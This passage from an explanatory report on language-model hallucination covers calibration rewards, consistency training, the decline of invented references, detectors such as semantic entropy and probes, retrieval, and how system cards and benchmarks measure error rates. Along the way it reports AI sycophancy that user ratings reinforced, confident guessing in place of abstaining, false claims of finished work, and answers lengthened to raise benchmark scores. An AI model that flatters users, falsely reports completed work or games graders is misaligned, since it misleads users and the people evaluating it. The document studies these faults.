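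That result is less impressive than it looks, because a model that answers 62% of HotpotQA questions correctly could get a calibration error near zero by attaching "62%" to every answer. Its average Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24. The right-or-wrong model scored 0.37 and the Brier-trained model 0.21, so a model could get most of the improvement by giving every answer the same confidence. The Brier-trained model's confidence does help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.69, but on HotpotQA the token probabilities of the right-or-wrong model's answers did slightly better, at 0.72. A user who sees "62%" may assume that the model has assessed that particular answer more closely than it has.

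On the six other tests, which covered general knowledge, mathematics and science, the trained model's confidence was still off by about 21 points on average. This was much better than before training but far worse than the 3 points on HotpotQA. In another variant, Damani and colleagues added a short warm-up on 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis for models trained on mathematics. This gave the best calibration of all, but accuracy on subjects outside mathematics dropped significantly, possibly because the warm-up made the model lose some of its earlier knowledge.

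Both this study and the one by Wei and colleagues used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The results show that the rewards work as intended at that size, but not which rewards the leading developers use.

### Training for the same answer

These methods score each answer separately, so a model loses nothing specifically for contradicting itself. Consistency training addresses this directly. In one common form, the developer takes a question x and the model's own answer y, then writes a version x′ that differs only in ways that should not matter. It might be a paraphrase, a new layout, or the same question with "I think it's B" added. Training then minimises

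−log p(y | x′)

so that the model becomes more likely to give the same answer to the altered question.

This formula has no term for whether an answer is true. If the model answers "Perfect Guard Group Buy" to "What does PGGB stand for?", consistency training will teach it to give that answer however the user words the question. The training turns a confabulation into a stable error, which is harder to detect. Developers can avoid this by training only on answers they have checked, but then they need a grader, as with the other methods.

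Training for consistency also requires deciding which changes to a prompt should not affect the answer. A model should keep a right answer when a user only asks "Are you sure?", but it should consider new evidence such as "The label on the bottle says 5 mg." *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training a model not to give in to users can also make it worse at changing its answer for good reasons. A model that ignored all objections would not have made the corrections that Fanous and colleagues saw in their experiments.

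Calibration rewards offer a more modest kind of consistency. When Damani and colleagues drew several answers to the same question, the model trained with the Brier reward still contradicted itself, but it was less likely to give contradictory answers high confidence. The lower confidence would have given a user some warning.

### What longer reasoning does to factual errors

Developers have also trained models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer, but the evidence on whether this reduces hallucination is mixed. OpenAI's o3 hallucinated more than o1, and Damani and colleagues cite several 2025 studies in which reasoning models were worse calibrated and hallucinated more than base models, especially after training that rewarded only correctness. But Gemini 4 Carbon did much better on Google's set of easy questions at a high effort setting than at a low one. DeepSeek-R1 could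 also count letters because it spelled the word out.

The HotpotQA experiment helps separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the reward usually used to train it. Both trained models reasoned before answering. With the right-or-wrong reward, calibration on the six other tests became worse than before training, and with the Brier reward it became much better. So reasoning does not inevitably cause overconfidence. Damani and colleagues also have the model state its confidence at the end, which avoids the difficulty Nakkiran and colleagues described of predicting at the outset where a long calculation will lead.

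Reasoning training with the right-or-wrong reward raised accuracy on HotpotQA by 23 points, though some of the gain may come from learning the expected format, because the grading required an exact match. On the other six tests, accuracy rose by less than a point. This pattern is roughly what one should expect, because reasoning can combine paragraphs in the prompt, spell a word or check a sum, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as what PGGB stands for. The model can use the extra steps to detect that it lacks the fact, if its training has rewarded that.

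### Which published faults have disappeared?

The experiments above tried the cycle on small models. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Stanford researchers Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models to see what has happened to commercial models over several years. They ran the original set-ups on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line and compared the effect in September 2026 with the one first published. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained.

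| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, inventing references, abandoning correct answers when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Hallucinating in specialised subjects, inventing names of software packages |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly matters of preference and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Praising what the user prefers, favouring one's own work as a judge, choosing "random" numbers unevenly |

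The 16-month lifetime that some reports give for a weakness comes from Gubailovsky (2026), *AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more*, an article for the Russian magazine TechInsider. It reports that almost half of the weaknesses disappeared, on average 16 months after publication. Queen and Zou's own summary is that most of the findings had either expired or substantially weakened within 15 months. Neither figure means that a typical fault is gone in a year and a half, since Gubailovsky also reports that about 60% of the faults were still visible two years after publication. Lifetimes varied widely. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic within about six weeks of the finding, while a stereotype about Black women lasted more than three years.

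The clearest success is the drop in invented references. In 2023, William Walters and Esther Isabel Wilder found that 55% of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews did not exist. *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli, 2024) reported rates of 39.6% for GPT-3.5, 28.6% for GPT-4 and 91.4% for Google's Bard. When Queen and Zou sent Walters and Wilder's prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely invented a reference. *The Shelf Life of LLM Findings* (Turner, 2026), a commentary on the study, describes the rate for the best current models as at or close to zero.

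Scientific papers still contain many invented references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 invented ones. This is consistent with low rates in the newest models, because the papers came out before those models, their writers may have used weaker ones, and even a low rate produces many false references when enough people use the tools and don't check.

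In the Stanford study, Queen and Zou found that many measured faults went away, but they did not establish why, so the study does not show that measuring and retraining works. Developers may have trained against a fault on purpose, or larger and better models may have lost it without any special effort. The original prompts had also been public for months or years, so some could have ended up in training data.

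The choice of findings also matters, because developers are most likely to know about widely cited faults and be embarrassed by them. A fairer test of the cycle would match each famous fault with an equally old one that few people had noticed, and use newly written questions for both. If only the famous faults had faded, that would suggest developers were patching what critics had named. There is slight evidence of this in the existing results, since invented references have nearly disappeared while hallucination in specialised subjects has only declined. But references are also easier to check automatically, and so easier to train against, which would produce the same pattern without selective patching.

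### Why flattery is harder to train away

The finding that flattery has grown applies only to one specific habit, praise that follows the user's stated preference. Queen and Zou classed six of their eleven findings about sycophancy and deception as expired, including the tendency to give up a correct answer when challenged. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies on users' personal decisions and found no trend over time. Every model offered more considerations for the option the user already leaned towards than against it.

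Any competent grader will penalize a model for miscounting letters, but people may reward it for flattery because they often like being agreed with. A Stanford study in *Science* found that all 11 leading systems it tested were sycophantic to some degree, and Fortune (2026) reports that people trusted and preferred the systems more when they justified the users' convictions. If users' approval is part of the reward, the same training cycle that removes other faults will reinforce flattery.

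In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model was enthusiastic about almost any idea, including harmful ones. According to Gubailovsky, the company acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on users' immediate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* also cites a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher, who found that training models to be warmer can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

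A developer can also make a model flatter users less. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT-5 flattered users and reinforced their delusions less than ChatGPT-4o did, but still did both to a substantial degree. The same study tested one model through its programming interface twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. Measurements of this fault can therefore be out of date by the time researchers publish them.

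## Can a false answer be caught before the user sees it?

Training doesn't eliminate all false answers, so developers can add safeguards that run each time someone uses the model. These safeguards can compare several of the model's answers to the same question, monitor its internal activity while it writes, or give it documents to answer from. Each method misses some kinds of error, and a filter that blocks suspicious answers will also block some correct ones.

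### Comparing several answers

A model that invents an expansion for PGGB will often invent a different one next time. The two-sample check that Kalai and colleagues ran on SimpleQA relies on this. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, uses more samples and expresses the amount of disagreement as a number:

1. The software asks the model the question ten times at temperature 1, so that the answers can vary. It draws one more answer at temperature 0.1, which is the answer to be judged.
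2. A second language model sorts the ten answers into groups with the same meaning, by checking whether they entail each other in the context of the question.
3. The software adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescales the totals so that they sum to one, and computes the entropy.

If P(c) is the resulting probability of group c, the formula is

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

When the probabilities are not available, the software can use each group's share of the ten answers instead, which worked about as well. Suppose that five answers expand PGGB in one way, three in another and two in a third. The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so

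SE = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 ≈ 1.03

The entropy is measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. If all ten answers agree, they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is zero. Ten different answers would give an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30. The system withholds an answer if the entropy is above a threshold chosen by the developer.

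Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for predicting wrong answers. Entropy computed from the exact wording, which treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers, scored 0.691. Asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698. These results are dated, since the models were Llama 2, Falcon and an early Mistral.

Checking a long answer for consistency needs an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may cover different facts without contradicting each other. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Disagreement among these answers was a better sign of a false claim than GPT-4's own judgement.

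The grouping step can make mistakes, as it did when it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, say the groups can also depend on the order in which the software compares the answers. Their method lets an answer belong partly to several groups, and they report steadier estimates when there are few samples.

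### Errors that the model repeats

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that a model repeats consistently. If a model gives the wrong answer "Perfect Guard Group Buy" ten times in a row, the entropy is zero, as it would be for a right answer repeated ten times. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and intend the method only for confabulations.

Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy on four open models. Its AUROCs were 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on errors that the model repeated every time, so it was often worse than guessing on those. This is partly because they selected the repeated errors for never varying, while some right answers do vary and so score as more likely to be wrong. But every other method they tried, including probes of the model's internal activity, also did worse on repeated errors.

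Such errors are fairly common. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B gave identical output in all ten runs for about 12% of its hallucinations on one set of questions. Sampling at a lower temperature makes these errors more common. *HACK* (2025) found more hallucinations with low semantic entropy at temperature 0.5 than at 1.

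Repeated errors make it hard to promise a low error rate. Suppose a developer wants at most 10% of displayed answers to be wrong. The usual method is to take questions with known answers and choose the highest entropy threshold that meets the target. If too many of the answers with zero entropy are wrong, no threshold will work. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, where entropy methods couldn't bring the error rate down to 15% unless the model declined nearly everything. Adding a probe of the model's internal activity lowered the achievable error rate. The probe generally helped on the other models and tests too, although adding it to semantic entropy didn't reliably improve results on the hardest medical questions. All four models were small, with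 3 to 8 billion parameters.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, varied the wording, instructions and sampling settings for two small models and identified questions that a model never answered correctly and never expressed doubt about. (They call these errors "confabulations", almost the reverse of Farquhar and colleagues' usage.) When one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know", this group fell from 36% to 4% of failed questions. That drop overstates the benefit for users, because a question left the group if the model expressed doubt even once under any of the conditions.

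Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed, on average, half of the stubborn errors that remained, though results varied widely between detectors. They also gave higher hallucination scores to expressions of doubt (0.57) than to these errors (0.42). If a test counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, a detector will therefore score better by flagging replies that would not have misled anyone.

### Reading the model's internal activity

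A probe can judge a single answer, without drawing any more. In its simplest form, it takes the activations h for a token and computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ turns any number into a probability, and training sets w and b from answers labelled right or wrong.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web to label these items in long answers from five open models. Together with some short answers, these gave about 25,000 training examples. On Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87. A second probe, trained along with a small set of extra parameters inside the model, reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy adapted to long text. The second probe caught 72% of invented items when its threshold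 was set to wrongly flag 10% of genuine ones, and it caught 71% on medical questions, which were not in its training data.

The labels were imperfect. When the researchers planted errors in passages from Wikipedia, the labelling system found 80.6% of them but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. The probe may also miss errors in which every item is real. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy, a real person, with a famous, real paper that he did not write.

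Other studies have found that probes do worse on unfamiliar material. The trained detector that Farquhar and colleagues used for comparison did worse on questions from a different dataset. Tan and colleagues saw the same on most of their tests. In detecting Llama 3.1 8B's repeated errors on science questions, a probe trained on science questions had an AUROC of 0.79, while one trained on trivia had 0.73. They raised the trivia-trained probe's AUROC to 0.83 by also reading the activity of a second model as it processed the first model's answer. Different models seldom repeat the same errors, which may explain the improvement.

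Some of the high scores reported for detectors come from badly designed tests. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detectors on six collections of answers. In four of the collections, the prompt contained both the right answer and a false one, so a detector could do well by picking up differences in wording. A simple program that compared only the texts scored 0.98 on one of these four collections.

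On a fifth collection, which didn't have this flaw, two trained probes scored about 0.91, while detectors that learned without labels scored close to chance. The sixth collection consisted of answers written from retrieved documents, and every detector scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it. These scores are rough because the collection had only about 100 test answers, but none was significantly better than chance. Obeso and colleagues may have had better results because they had far more training data and looked mainly for invented items, not contradictions of a document.

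The advantage of labelled examples also has some theoretical support. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that a detector that sees only correct statements would have to identify the true language, which is the same obstacle faced by the generators that Kalavasis and colleagues studied. Reliable detection becomes possible in principle if the detector also sees statements labelled as wrong.

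### Giving the model documents to answer from

In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents, or the web, for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. This can correct an error that the model would otherwise repeat every time.

In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval with 50 questions about a 156-page German guideline on mouth cancer. Their software cut the guideline into passages of about 400 tokens, searched them by meaning and by exact words, and put the five best matches in the prompt. Five models answered every question with and without the passages.

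According to an automated judge, retrieval reduced the share of answers containing hallucinations from 42% to 4%, with declines in all five models. Average accuracy rose by 0.64 points on a five-point scale. The three weaker models became clearly more accurate, but the gains for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 were too small to distinguish from chance.

Vollmer and colleagues didn't tell their three human experts which answers had used retrieval, but the experts guessed correctly 98.5% of the time. The researchers therefore relied more on the automated judge, although the same clues may have affected its scores. The reference answers also came from the guideline the models had just received, so the test favours retrieval over an answer based on other good sources. Still, these problems probably don't fully explain a drop from 42% to 4%.

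Retrieval can give the model the wrong document. In the mouth cancer study, the search placed the right passage among its five results 92% of the time. Web searches can be less dependable, and *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) warns that their results may be incomplete, noisy or a poor match for the question. A passage can also come from an outdated edition. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes an audit of 606 cases that an automated checker had flagged, of which 37 were mismatches between versions.

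The model can also have the right document and still contradict it or go beyond it. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, had a small model, Qwen3-14B, check 213 hospital prescriptions for mistakes. The software used each drug's code to find its official leaflet, which avoids retrieving a similar but wrong passage. The model hallucinated on 42 prescriptions without the leaflets and on 10 with them. The leaflets covered every drug in the test, so the model had the relevant information in those 10 cases too.

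A third failure is a citation that doesn't support the claim. Vollmer and colleagues used their retrieval logs to check whether citations were grounded in the retrieved passages, and found that 51% to 89% were, depending on the model. In the cardiology audit, experts confirmed 59 entries as hallucinations, of which six involved an invented attribution and 25 had a wrong numerical threshold. Checking that the cited guideline exists would not catch a wrong threshold attributed to it.

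Retrieval doesn't always help. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* cites a comparison by Rewthamrongsris and colleagues on antibiotics for preventing heart infections, in which retrieval barely changed one commercial model's accuracy and lowered that of two others. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, methods that added outside knowledge corrected only about 20% of the stubborn errors they detected.

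### Extra computation, false alarms and lost answers

Measuring semantic entropy requires the model to write ten answers, which is about ten times as much text. Software must then compare the answers, and if all ten differ, that means checking 45 pairs in both directions. Probes need much less computation. The ones Obeso and colleagues built run while the model is writing and add almost no delay, but they require access to the model's activations, which users of most commercial models don't have.

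False alarms can waste computation, and they can also keep right answers from the user. Suppose a detector catches 70% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 10% of right ones. These rates are close to the best result of Obeso and colleagues for individual items. The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers if the system blocks everything the detector flags.

| Wrong before filtering | Wrong answers blocked | Right answers blocked | Wrong among those shown |
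|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 140 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 7.7% |
| 5% | 35 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 1.7% |
| 1% | 7 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 0.3% |

When the model's error rate is 20%, the detector blocks 140 wrong answers and 80 right ones, a tradeoff many users would accept. When the error rate is 1%, it blocks seven wrong answers and 99 right ones. So the same detector becomes less worthwhile as the model improves, unless wrong answers are very harmful. A higher threshold would block fewer right answers but let more wrong ones through.

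Long answers make false alarms more likely. Suppose a detector has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each correct name or date, independently of the others. In an answer with 20 correct names and dates, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A system that blocked the whole answer after one flag would therefore block most answers this long, even when every name and date was correct.

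Obeso and colleagues tried blocking answers on SimpleQA, where Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Blocking enough answers to meaningfully reduce hallucinations also removed about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical for ordinary use. In the cardiology audit, 284 of the 606 flags (47%) were real hallucinations and 235 (39%) were the checker's mistakes. Agreement between the study's four set-ups helped somewhat in identifying the real ones. When all four had a flag on the same entry, it was a real hallucination 56% of the time, compared with 26% when only one did.

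When a system flags an answer, it can search for more evidence, display a warning or ask a person to check instead of blocking the answer. A false alarm then causes some delay but doesn't withhold a right answer. The prescription study suggests how this can work, although its model checked doctors' prescriptions and not its own answers. With the leaflets, the model flagged all 62 faulty prescriptions and 15 sound ones. Two junior pharmacists working without it found 34 of the faulty prescriptions and wrongly rejected 9 sound ones. When they could see the model's alerts and the leaflet text behind them, they found 61 and wrongly rejected 5, in about half the time.

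## How do developers test for these faults before release?

Developers decide whether to release a model partly by testing it for false answers. These tests count errors in different ways, so the same set of answers can have a "hallucination rate" of 24% or 60%.

### From training to release

During training, developers test intermediate versions of the model, called checkpoints, to see whether a new reward or set of examples has helped. When training ends, they run a larger test suite on the final version, compare the results with the previous model's, decide whether to release the new one, and publish a system card.

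OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes some of these stages for Astra, a model released in September 2026. Before OpenAI's staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent, it had to pass "blocking" tests of whether it stays within the limits people set, then go through a period of restricted use. OpenAI wrote some of the tests in the card after Astra's training ended, so Astra could not have trained on them.

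OpenAI tests for hallucination using ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models reported a factual error. It removes identifying details, has the new model respond, and measures how often the response contains any factual error and how often it repeats the one the user reported. On both measures, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at the lowest reasoning settings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a smaller improvement two months earlier, when Sol made only slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated the reported ones significantly less often.

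Repeated errors are the weaker measure, because a new model could avoid the reported error by making a different one.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also simulated the release. It took past conversations with GPT-5.5 from users who allow such use, had Sol write a new final response to each, and used another model to label the faults. It did the same with GPT-5.5 for comparison. The simulation predicted that Sol would show 10% less concealed uncertainty and make about 30% fewer false claims of having completed work than GPT-5.5.

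It also predicted some increases, apparently including one in fabricated facts. OpenAI did not consider these increases particularly high-risk, because fabricated facts were very rare overall and the labelling model was known to be imprecise in that category. The card's two sources of evidence on factual errors may therefore conflict.

The simulation is approximate. When OpenAI compared simulated GPT-5.5 conversations with real ones, half the categories were off by a factor of 1.5 or more. The statistical test for changes could also flag up to one in ten categories in which nothing had changed. Still, the simulated conversations are much closer to ordinary use than those in the test on reported errors.

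Another test in the Astra card checks for unsupported answers caused by a missing tool. The model gets a task that would normally require a web search but has no search tool, and it fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge that the tool was unavailable. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra.

### No published limit on factual errors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "High" and "Critical" levels of ability in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, and a model that reaches either level needs stronger safeguards. Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The hallucination sections of the two cards contain no comparable threshold. The Astra card has about one page on hallucinations out of more than 70.

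According to the GPT-5.6 card, the simulation suggested that prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses. OpenAI judged that the absolute rate was still low and that the model met its "safety bar", but the card doesn't give a number for the bar.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also focus on severe harms, such as help with building weapons. No leading developer appears to have published a factual error rate above which it would not release a model, although some may have internal limits.

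A single limit would be hard to choose because people use the same model for tasks where errors do very different amounts of harm. A developer could instead adopt a rule that each model must hallucinate no more than the last. That rule would have blocked o3's release in 2025, even though o3 gave more right answers than o1, so developers have some reason not to adopt it.

### What the cards leave out

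OpenAI expects error rates on the reported conversations to be much higher than in ordinary use. The test can therefore show that a new model is better than an old one, but not how often a typical user will get a false answer.

The Astra card also includes little about inconsistency in factual answers. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, OpenAI reports how often the model stays safe in all n attempts. The hallucination section has no equivalent measure, such as the share of questions a model gets right every time. Google researchers' *Humanity's First Exam* measures this, but it is separate from the card.

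Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a net score, which is right answers minus wrong ones. Readers also need the separate counts, because two models can have the same net score even if one gives many more wrong answers. On 100 questions, a model with 50 right and 10 wrong answers has a net score of 40, and so does one with 70 right and 30 wrong.

Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro reports 72.1% accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. It doesn't show how often the model answered the other 27.9% wrongly and how often it declined to answer. On a different test, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*, the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 88% of the questions it didn't get right. It probably guessed often on Google's test too.

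Developers also choose which results to publish. When OpenAI opened a website for safety results in May 2025, it said the site covered "a subset" of its evaluations, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*.

### The main kinds of test

The simplest tests consist of short factual questions. One question in SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, is who received the IEEE's Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Google researchers later found incorrect reference answers, near-duplicates and an uneven mix of topics in SimpleQA, and selected 1,000 questions for SimpleQA Verified. Short questions are easy to grade, but they don't test whether a model can write a page without a mistake.

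AA-Omniscience also asks short questions, but it is designed to measure whether a model abstains when it should. A suitable question would be "What does PGGB stand for in genomics?" Artificial Analysis, a company that tests other companies' models, launched the test in November 2025. The test adds points for a right answer, subtracts points for a wrong one and leaves the score unchanged for an abstention. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that a model should never make up a fact, but that an attempt that may fail can be useful in other work, such as writing code.

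Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* describes the first version of the test, which had 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. A program based on a language model wrote them from academic and industry sources. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* covers the version launched in October 2026, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it for that reason, so a lower score doesn't mean a model got worse. Only some of the questions are public. Across 86 models, average net scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points, which suggests that few models gained an advantage from seeing the public ones in training.

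Version 1.1 of the test has 3,000 questions, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists one run of each, so the test can't show whether a model would give the same answer again.

For long answers, graders check each claim separately. FActScore (2023) uses prompts for biographies, such as "Tell me a bio of Alan Turing." LongFact (2024) uses prompts for detailed accounts of particular objects and concepts. If a biography contains the sentence "Turing, born in London in 1912, studied at Cambridge", the grading software splits it into three claims, about his birthplace, birth year and university, then looks for evidence on each.

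Models hallucinate much less on these tests when they can search the web. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* reports rates of 1.0% to 5.7% on biographies for five models from the GPT-5 generation and the one before. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* reports rates of 3.7% to 37.7% for the same five models and two others. These models are now out of date, but the comparison shows why a hallucination rate means little unless the developer states whether the model could search.

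A fourth kind of test supplies a document and checks whether the answer stays within it. Each item in FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind introduced in December 2024, contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, and an instruction to answer only from the document. The request might be to explain why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. An answer passes only if it deals with the request and the document supports all its claims. Without the first condition, a model could pass by answering "The company faced challenges", which the document would support but which wouldn't explain the fall.

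HalluHard, which Dongyang Fan and colleagues published in February 2026, tests models in longer conversations. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and code. A conversation might begin with a question about the treatment a guideline recommends and continue with follow-up questions about dosage and exceptions. The model must cite a source for its factual claims, which lets the test catch answers that cite a real guideline for a recommendation the guideline doesn't contain.

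Even the best performer in the original study, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate of about 30%. Without search, its rate was about 60%. Newer models have since replaced it, so these figures are out of date.

### How a grader decides

A second language model usually grades the answers to short questions. It receives the question, a reference answer and the tested model's answer, which it labels correct, incorrect or not attempted. The AA-Omniscience benchmark adds a category for partial answers.

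The grader needs detailed rules for borderline cases. SimpleQA's instructions give the example of a paper with about 120,000 citations. An answer of "124k" is correct because it rounds to the reference answer, while "113k" is incorrect. "More than 50k" counts as not attempted because it is true but too vague to answer the question. A model can therefore avoid being marked wrong by being vague, just as it can by abstaining.

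Long answers take more judgement to grade, because the grader must identify the claims, find evidence and decide whether it is sufficient. HalluHard's grader searches the web and reads the full text of cited sources, including PDFs. FACTS Grounding used three graders, built on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and averaged their verdicts. Averaging should reduce the effect of any grader that favours its own company's models, though it can't correct a mistake that all three make.

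Length can also distort grades. OpenAI's HealthBench tests score medical conversations against criteria written by doctors, and a longer answer has more chances to satisfy them. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI therefore subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the correction was

1.47 × (3,185 − 2,000)/500 ≈ 3.5 points

which lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. Without this correction, a developer could raise the score by training the model to write more, even if the extra text didn't help patients or doctors.

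### The several meanings of "hallucination rate"

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 24 incorrectly and declines to answer 16. Its hallucination rate depends on what the number of wrong answers is divided by.

| Definition | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers among all questions | 24/100 | 24% |
| Wrong answers among questions attempted | 24/84 | 29% |
| Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly (AA-Omniscience) | 24/40 | 60% |

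OpenAI has used the first definition for SimpleQA. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives the August 2025 version of GPT-5 an accuracy of 46% and a hallucination rate of 49%, which leaves 5% for abstentions. The same answers would have a hallucination rate of about 91%, or 49/(49 + 5), under the AA-Omniscience definition.

Partial answers also affect the AA-Omniscience rate, because they count among the answers that are not correct but not among the wrong ones. If the grader reclassified four of the 24 wrong answers as partial, the rate would fall from 60% (24/40) to 50% (20/40).

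For long answers, the error rate can mean the share of claims that are false or the share of responses that contain a false claim. If ten biographies each contain 20 claims, one of them false, the rate is 5% by the first measure and 100% by the second. OpenAI's test on reported conversations uses the second, stricter measure.

The AA-Omniscience definition is useful because it isolates what a model does when it doesn't have the right answer, but it doesn't reflect how much the model knows. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard for the first version.

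The rate can also get worse when a model learns something. Claude Fable 5.2, at maximum effort, has the highest accuracy on version 1.1, 79%, and a net score of 67. It therefore gets about 12% of the questions wrong and leaves about 9% unanswered or partly answered, so its rate is 12/21, or about 57%. If it learned the answers to 1% of the questions, all ones on which it now abstains, the rate would rise to 12/20, or 60%, without any new false answers.

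Artificial Analysis includes the hallucination rate in its Intelligence Index, a widely followed ranking of models. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10%, and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. In the example, the extra right answer adds 0.10 points through accuracy but subtracts about 0.14 points through the higher hallucination rate, so the model's index would fall slightly. Using wrong answers as a share of all questions instead would avoid this.

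Despite this quirk, the index partly implements the scoring change that Kalai and colleagues recommend. Developers who want a high ranking now have a reason to train models to abstain.

### Scores in late 2026

The leading models differ greatly in how often they guess. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a guess rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. A few weeks earlier, it had reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 ran at maximum effort, and Gemini 4 Carbon ran at high effort.

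GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% is measured only over the questions it didn't get right, so it doesn't mean that 59% of its answers are false. A model with that rate would give wrong answers to about 12% of all questions if it got 80% right, and to about 35% if it got only 40% right.

The table shows rates and accuracy for four models. The last column is the rate multiplied by the share of questions the model did not answer correctly. For the two Claude models, both error figures come from subtracting the net score from accuracy.

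| Model and effort setting | Test version | Right | Hallucination rate (AA-Omniscience) | Wrong among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, high | 1 | 56% | 88% | about 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum | 1 | 67% | about 73% | about 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 1.1 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 1.1 | at least 45% | 4% | at most about 2% |

Fable 5.2 hallucinates about 14 times as often as Carbon by the AA-Omniscience definition, but it gives perhaps 10 more wrong answers per 100 questions and has the highest accuracy of any model on the test. Someone might prefer Fable if they can check its answers, and Carbon otherwise.

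Google's models have changed the most. Gemini 3 Pro guessed on 88% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, and about a year later the rates for Argon and Carbon were between 4% and 11%. The versions of the test differ, but removing easy questions can hardly explain a drop this large. Google has probably trained the newer models to decline to answer much more often.

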